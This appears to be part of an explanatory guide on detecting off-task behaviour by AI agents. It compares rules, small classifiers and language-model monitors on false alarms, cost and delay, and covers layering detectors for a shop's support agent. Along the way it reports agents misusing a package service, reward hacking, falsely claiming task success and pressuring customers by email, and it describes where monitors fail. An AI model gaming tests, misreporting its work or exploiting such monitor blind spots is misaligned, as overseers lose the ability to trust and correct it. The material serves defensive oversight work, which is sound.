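Some permissions are both dangerous and necessary. A security-testing agent has to attack its target, and a support agent has to write to customers. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the Slack rule strict enough to stop the remaining attacks also made the agent fail most ordinary tasks. OpenAI's package service was a narrower substitute for open internet access, but agents found a way to misuse it, and OpenAI eventually removed it from that research environment.

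## False alarms, speed and cost, alone and in combination

The shop could add a detector that reads every run to look for off-task behaviour inside the boundary. Suppose it flags 90% of off-task runs and 1% of legitimate ones. If off-task runs are rare, most of its alarms will still be wrong, and staff may stop reading them. The detector also takes time and money to run.

These practical limits are the third point of disagreement. Supporters of rules and small classifiers argue that a language model is too slow and expensive to check every action. Supporters of language-model monitors reply that a cheap detector saves nothing if people have to sort through its false alarms. Others want to combine the methods, but combining them helps only under certain conditions.

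### Why most alarms are wrong

Suppose 100 of 100,000 runs are off-task. The detector flags 90 of them, but it also flags 1% of the other 99,900 runs, which is 999. Of its 1,089 alarms, only 90 (8.3%) are right. In general:

```
precision = p × D / (p × D + (1 − p) × F)
```

Here *p* is the share of runs that are off-task (the base rate), *D* is the detection rate and *F* is the false-alarm rate. Raising *D* to 100% would lift precision to only 9.1%. For half the alarms to be correct, *F* would have to fall to about 0.09%, which means only 90 false alarms.

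Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this formula to computer security. In the paper's example, a small office network produces a million log records a day, and two break-ins affect ten records each. Even if a detector catches all 20 of those records, only about two-thirds of its alarms are right at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, and about 2% at 1 in 1,000. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits an intrusion detector more than the detection rate does, and expected that staff would learn to ignore the alarms if too many were false, even if they had time to check every one.

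The result depends heavily on the base rate, which few companies know. If one run in 100 were off-task instead of one in 1,000, the shop's detector would have a precision of 48%.

A low false-alarm rate per call can mean a much higher rate per run. Anthropic's 0.4% rate for auto mode is per tool call. If legitimate runs have 40 calls each and errors are independent, a detector with that rate raises at least one false alarm in about 15% of them.

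Most published tests contain so many bad runs that they hide how many of a detector's alarms would be false when attacks are rare. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases. They then calculated the precision of detectors if 2% of runs were attacks. A logistic regression with an AUROC of 0.879 would have a precision of 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for each correct one. AlignmentCheck, a language-model monitor with an AUROC of 0.930, would have a precision of 9.6%, so switching to a language model doesn't solve the false-alarm problem.

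The kind of legitimate work also affects precision. The logistic regression's precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on how many of the harmless runs resembled attacks.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gives a similar example for detecting agents that fail their tasks. In its test set, 87% of runs failed, and precision was at least 97%. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the best detector's precision would be 25% if 5% of runs failed and 6% if 1% did.

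### False alarms from rules and from language models

Rules can have very low or very high false-alarm rates, depending on how closely they match what the task forbids. *TACT-Bench* (2026) compared rules derived by hand from a written policy with two language-model guards on the same agent. The rules blocked no legitimate calls, while the guards blocked 4.3% and 8.2% of them. However, the rules blocked only three calls in total, compared with 21 and 51 for the guards, so they raised no false alarms partly because they rarely applied.

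*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested a much looser kind of rule. It applied 847 text patterns from public security rule sets to coding agents' runs, half of which included a harmful action outside the task. It also tested a language-model monitor, using GPT-4.1-mini, on the same runs.

| Detector | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision if 8.1% of runs are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
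| 847 text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 8.9% |
| Language-model monitor | 95.4% | 5.6% | 60% |

Chance also explains many of the patterns' correct flags. Only 23% of the correct flags came within three steps after the agent first went wrong, about the same as for a detector that picks a step at random. The patterns often matched harmless code before the agent went wrong.

This is strong evidence against general lists of suspicious text, but not against a task boundary, because none of the 847 patterns was written for a particular task. A task boundary uses rules specific to the task, such as a rule for one ticket that a refund must name order 4812.

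The language model's advantage also depended on the test set. On a larger set of runs, built from the incident templates the team had used to develop the patterns, the language model had a false-alarm rate of 36.4%, compared with 18.6% for the patterns. Felicia and colleagues consider the smaller set fairer because its templates were new. But a monitor whose false-alarm rate can change by a factor of six between test sets needs testing on the work it will monitor.

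### Small classifiers against language models

Two studies compare small classifiers directly with language-model monitors. Each concerns a fault related to off-task behaviour, not off-task behaviour itself.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), the first study, tests classifiers for detecting "false success", in which an agent reports that it has finished a task but the database shows otherwise. Advani collected 9,876 customer-service runs from τ²-bench and 1,879 runs from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use personal apps such as email and shopping. The classifiers counted words and pairs of words, giving more weight to those that were rare in other runs. On AppWorld, the "words" were the names of the functions the agent called. A logistic regression or a tree ensemble then turned the counts into a score.

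On tasks absent from the training data, the tree ensemble had an AUROC of 0.83 on τ²-bench and 0.95 on AppWorld. Five language models, each tested with several prompts, never exceeded 0.65 on τ²-bench, even when the prompt included the full task specification. They tended to treat a confident closing message as proof that the agent had done the work.

Advani also reports that the classifier found four to eight times as many false successes for the same amount of human review. When each method flagged 10% of runs, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the best language model caught 13%.

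The published precision and detection rates imply that the two tests in that comparison had very different shares of false successes, about 7% of runs for the classifier and about 45% for the language model. When 45% of runs are false successes, a monitor that may flag only 10% of runs can catch at most 22% of the false successes, even if every flag is correct. The classifier is probably better at this task, given its higher AUROC, but not by a factor of four to eight.

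The AppWorld result is also narrower than it looks, because the classifier and the language models were given different tasks. All the runs had failed. The classifier separated false claims of success from honest admissions of failure, while the language models had to say whether the agent had completed its task. A monitor that correctly answered "no" every time, with equal confidence, would have an AUROC of 0.5, so the language models' best score of 0.54 is little evidence of how good their judgement is.

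The second study is about reward hacking, in which an agent passes an automatic test without doing the work the test is meant to measure. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained an encoder to turn each run of a command-line agent into 128 numbers, and a logistic regression to score those numbers. The encoder has about 14 million parameters and is a transformer, the same kind of neural network as a language model, but it generates no text and was trained only on labelled runs. It therefore counts as a conventional classifier, though a fairly elaborate one.

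The classifier's AUROC was 0.947, compared with 0.951 for a monitor running on GPT-5.4. The classifier had a harder test set, because some of its legitimate runs came from agents that were told to cheat but didn't. On the same runs as the monitor, the classifier's AUROC was 0.965, and at a false-alarm rate of 5% it detected 91% of the cheating, compared with 71% for the monitor.

These results relied on the agent's written reasoning. When Belenky and colleagues removed the reasoning from the test runs, the AUROC fell to 0.62. A new encoder trained without the reasoning reached 0.76. Language-model monitors that could read only the agent's actions and their results lost much less, with an AUROC of about 0.92 on the full dataset.

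The fall may be partly due to how the data was prepared. A language model had rewritten the agents' messages in the cheating runs to remove references to the instruction to cheat, but apparently not those in the legitimate runs. The encoder could have learned to recognise the rewriting as well as the cheating.

Both classifiers also had labelled examples from the setting they were tested in. Advani's logistic regression had an AUROC of only 0.70 when trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse. Adding 100 labelled examples of each class from the new setting raised the AUROC to 0.83. Doing this would be practical for a team that can find 100 bad runs.

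Abbasi and colleagues tried a bigger change by training several classifiers on one benchmark, AgentDrift, and testing them on AgentDojo, where most of the tools were different. None did better than chance. One had an AUROC of 0.996 when trained and tested on AgentDojo, probably in part because the attacks there contain fixed phrases. AlignmentCheck, which was trained on neither benchmark, still reached 0.930.

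A small classifier can therefore match or beat a language model on a familiar fault in familiar work, but it may be useless on other faults or in other work. The comparisons are also weak evidence about the strongest monitors available now, because most of the language models in Advani's test were old or small by the standards of late 2026.

### Delay and price

Fixed rules are generally the fastest. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026), which describes a security layer for agents, measured fixed checks at 30 to 400 microseconds and language-model checks at 150 to 500 milliseconds. AgentSpec's conditions took one to three milliseconds. Advani's tree ensemble took 1.2 milliseconds per run, compared with about four seconds for the language models. Trajectory Guard (32 milliseconds) and Belenky and colleagues' encoder (about 100 milliseconds) fall in between.

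Prices vary even more. Belenky and colleagues roughly estimate that their encoder uses a millionth of a dollar in electricity per run, while a GPT-5.4 monitor costs about a cent. Felicia and colleagues paid $0.30 per 1,000 steps for GPT-4.1-mini. *ScopeJudge* tested monitors on security-testing agents. At June 2026 prices, 1,000 calls cost $3.22 with the open model GLM-5.2 and a short history, and $17.64 with Claude Opus 4.8 and the full run.

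| Family | Delay per check | Price per 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| Rule gate | 0.03–3 ms | No model fee |
| Conventional classifier | 1–100 ms | About $0.001 for the small encoder |
| Language-model monitor | 0.15–4 s | About $0.30–$18 |

A check covers one call or step in some of these measurements and a whole run in others, so the table shows only orders of magnitude. It also leaves out the cost of writing rules and labelling runs, which can easily exceed the cost of running the checks.

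Delay matters when a detector blocks actions, because the agent must wait for its verdict. *ActPlane* (2026), which enforces rules in the operating system, reports that an agent's model takes 2 to 10 seconds per turn. Its rules added 1.9% to 8.4% to the run time of its test workloads, with the smallest increase for the agent's own tool calls. By contrast, a monitor that takes two seconds per call adds 80 seconds to a run of 40 calls.

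Checking only the tool calls that change something reduces the delay but doesn't eliminate it. For tests on τ²-bench, Yu and colleagues rebuilt a language-model checker that reads the conversation before each such call. Over 250 airline runs, the checker made 347 model calls and increased the average run time by 74%.

A four-second delay doesn't matter when runs are reviewed later. The shop could check the day's runs overnight with a slower, more capable model than would be practical to run before every call, but by then the agent may already have sent the money or the email. A reasonable compromise is to make the agent wait for a verdict before issuing refunds or sending emails, but not before looking up orders.

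The price of a language-model monitor depends mostly on how much it reads. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) gives a formula that amounts to:

```
cost = price_in × tokens_read + price_out × samples × tokens_written
```

The number of samples is how many times the monitor scores the same material before averaging the results. Suppose a run has 40 steps of 500 tokens each. A monitor that reads each step on its own reads 20,000 tokens in total. If it rereads the whole run so far at every step, it reads 410,000, about 20 times as many.

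Giving a monitor more context isn't always worth the extra cost. In ScopeJudge, showing the monitor the full run instead of the request and earlier calls nearly doubled the price but raised GLM-5.2's F1 only from 0.64 to 0.66. Felicia and colleagues' monitor flagged bad steps more promptly when it read the previous five steps than when it read the whole run. *MCAIR* (2026) found that, for a check after the run, giving GPT-4o mini the full run instead of the final answer raised average token use from 1,160 to 4,960. The paper's language-model checks took about one to three seconds.

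For a small business, however, the model's price may hardly matter. A shop that handles 1,000 tickets a day with four calls each would pay about $13 a day to check every call with GLM-5.2 at the ScopeJudge price. In the ScopeJudge test, the monitor caught 87% of the out-of-scope calls and half its flags were right, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 7%. At that rate, the shop would get about 280 false alarms a day, which would take a person more than nine hours to check at two minutes each. Support calls are probably easier to judge than security tests, but the staff time spent on false alarms could still cost far more than the monitor.

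### Using one detector to check another

The usual approach is to arrange the detectors in layers. Rules settle the clear cases, a cheap classifier sorts the rest, and a language model or a person reads what remains. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this idea to a 2001 method for finding objects in images, in which a fast first stage rejected most of the negative examples so that only the doubtful ones needed heavier computation. It also cites recent work in which a cheap classifier on a model's activations screened cases for a language-model classifier. The combination kept most of the language model's accuracy and cost little more to run than the activation classifier alone.

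Suppose the shop adds a second detector, with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, to check the 1,089 runs that the first one flagged. Staff get an alarm only if both detectors flag the run. The second detector flags 81 of the 90 off-task runs and about 50 of the 999 legitimate ones. Precision rises from 8.3% to 62%, but the shop misses nine more off-task runs. If the second detector is a language model that costs a cent per run, checking the flagged runs costs about $11, compared with $1,000 for checking all 100,000.

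This calculation assumes the detectors err independently, which they often don't. For example, the transition table wrongly flags the newsletter export that the owner asked for, and a language model given only the tool calls may well flag it too.

The results for 100,000 runs show how much the overlap matters:

| When staff get an alarm | Off-task runs caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
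| The first detector flags | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| Both flag, independent errors | 81 | 50 | 62% |
| Both flag, and the second repeats 30% of the first's false alarms | 81 | 300 | 21% |
| Both flag, and the second repeats all of them | 81 | 999 | 7.5% |
| Either flags, independent errors | 99 | 5,944 | 1.6% |
| Either flags, but both miss the same ten cases | 90 | 5,944 | 1.5% |

If the second detector repeats all of the first's false alarms, requiring both to flag a case makes the system slightly worse, because it loses nine cases and removes no false alarms. Shared misses help, because a second detector that misses only cases the first has already missed will confirm all 90 that the first caught.

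If the shop responds to an alarm from either detector, it catches nearly everything when the detectors' errors are independent, but it has to check 60 alarms for each real case. If both detectors miss the same cases, the second adds false alarms without catching anything more. Using either alarm makes sense if a miss would be disastrous, or if the added detector almost never raises a false alarm.

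### What happens when researchers combine detectors

Real detectors usually overlap. In Advani's test, the scores of the classifier and the best language model correlated at 0.41, and a weighted average of the two raised the AUROC only from 0.834 to 0.855. That gain might still be worthwhile for later review, but probably not if the agent has to wait four seconds for it.

Belenky and colleagues tested flagging a run when either their original encoder or the one trained without reasoning raised an alarm. On 500 runs, the original caught 143 of 167 cases of cheating. Adding the second caught seven more and raised 43 more false alarms. The original already detected almost everything that the second could detect from the actions alone.

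Combining detectors has been similarly disappointing in other fields. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) combined several detectors of AI-generated images. The combination's false-alarm rate was 9.4 times that of one of the detectors alone, so if 1% of images were synthetic, its precision would be 13%, compared with 57% for that detector. In *Cost-Aware Hierarchical Multi-Agent Ransomware Detection and Family Attribution* (2026), a language model reviewed 31% of the cases from a deterministic system. The average delay rose from 0.1 to 6.6 seconds, but F1 improved by only 0.004 because the deterministic system was already nearly right.

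A combined detector can also perform worse than its second layer alone if the first layer is inaccurate. Felicia and colleagues built a cascade in which the 847 text patterns checked every step and passed only uncertain ones to the language model. The patterns settled 74% of steps, which cut the cost by the same share. But the cascade had a false-alarm rate of 44.4%, compared with 5.6% for the language model alone, and a detection rate of 75.9%, compared with 95.4%. The patterns often flagged or cleared steps wrongly but with high confidence, so the language model never checked them.

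A rule should decide alone only where tests show that it is reliable. Reddy and colleagues' cancellation gate was reliable and should be allowed to block, but their baggage gate was usually wrong and should at most trigger a check by another detector.

*AgentBouncer* (2026) shows how much a cascade can save when rules handle the routine decisions. The system checks a coding agent's system calls against lists of permitted and forbidden resources, and sends any calls the lists don't settle to a language model. On ordinary bug-fixing tasks it needed an average of 7.8 model decisions, costing $0.0036 per task, while an earlier system, AgentSentinel, needed 63.7 model calls. AgentBouncer still increased the average time per task from 60 to 108 seconds, so layering reduced the delay but did not make it negligible.

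### Layers for the support agent

The shop's rules against customer exports, refunds of other orders and second refunds (actions A, B and C) should raise few false alarms, so the shop can use them alone.

Blocking the obvious cases first lowers the next layer's precision, because off-task behaviour is rarer in the runs that remain. Suppose the rules catch 60 of the 100 off-task runs, leaving 40 among almost 100,000 for the pair of detectors. At the same rates, the pair catches about 32 and still raises about 50 false alarms, so its precision falls from 62% to 39%. Overall, the shop catches 92 off-task runs instead of 81, but staff who read only the later alarms will find them less reliable than in the detectors' original test. The remaining cases are also likely to be subtler, which would lower the detection rate.

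A classifier that looks only at the sequence of tools would never pass on the run containing the email that presses a customer to drop a complaint (action D), so the language model would never check it. The shop should therefore skip the classifier for emails and send the text of each one, together with the ticket, straight to the language model. At roughly the ScopeJudge price for GLM-5.2, checking 1,000 emails a day would cost about $3.

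Human reviewers are usually the last layer, and the time they have determines the alarm threshold for every earlier layer. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* recommends choosing the threshold from the number of alarms that staff can handle. In Advani's test, flagging 5% of runs caught 51% of false successes, and 72% of the flags were correct. Flagging 20% of runs caught 89%, but only 31% of the flags were correct.

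At 1,000 tickets a day, the shop's first detector alone would raise about 11 alarms a day, and requiring both detectors to fire would leave about one. A manager could easily read 11 alarms, but on most days all but one of them would be false. Axelsson warned that people stop taking such alarms seriously long before they run out of time to read them.
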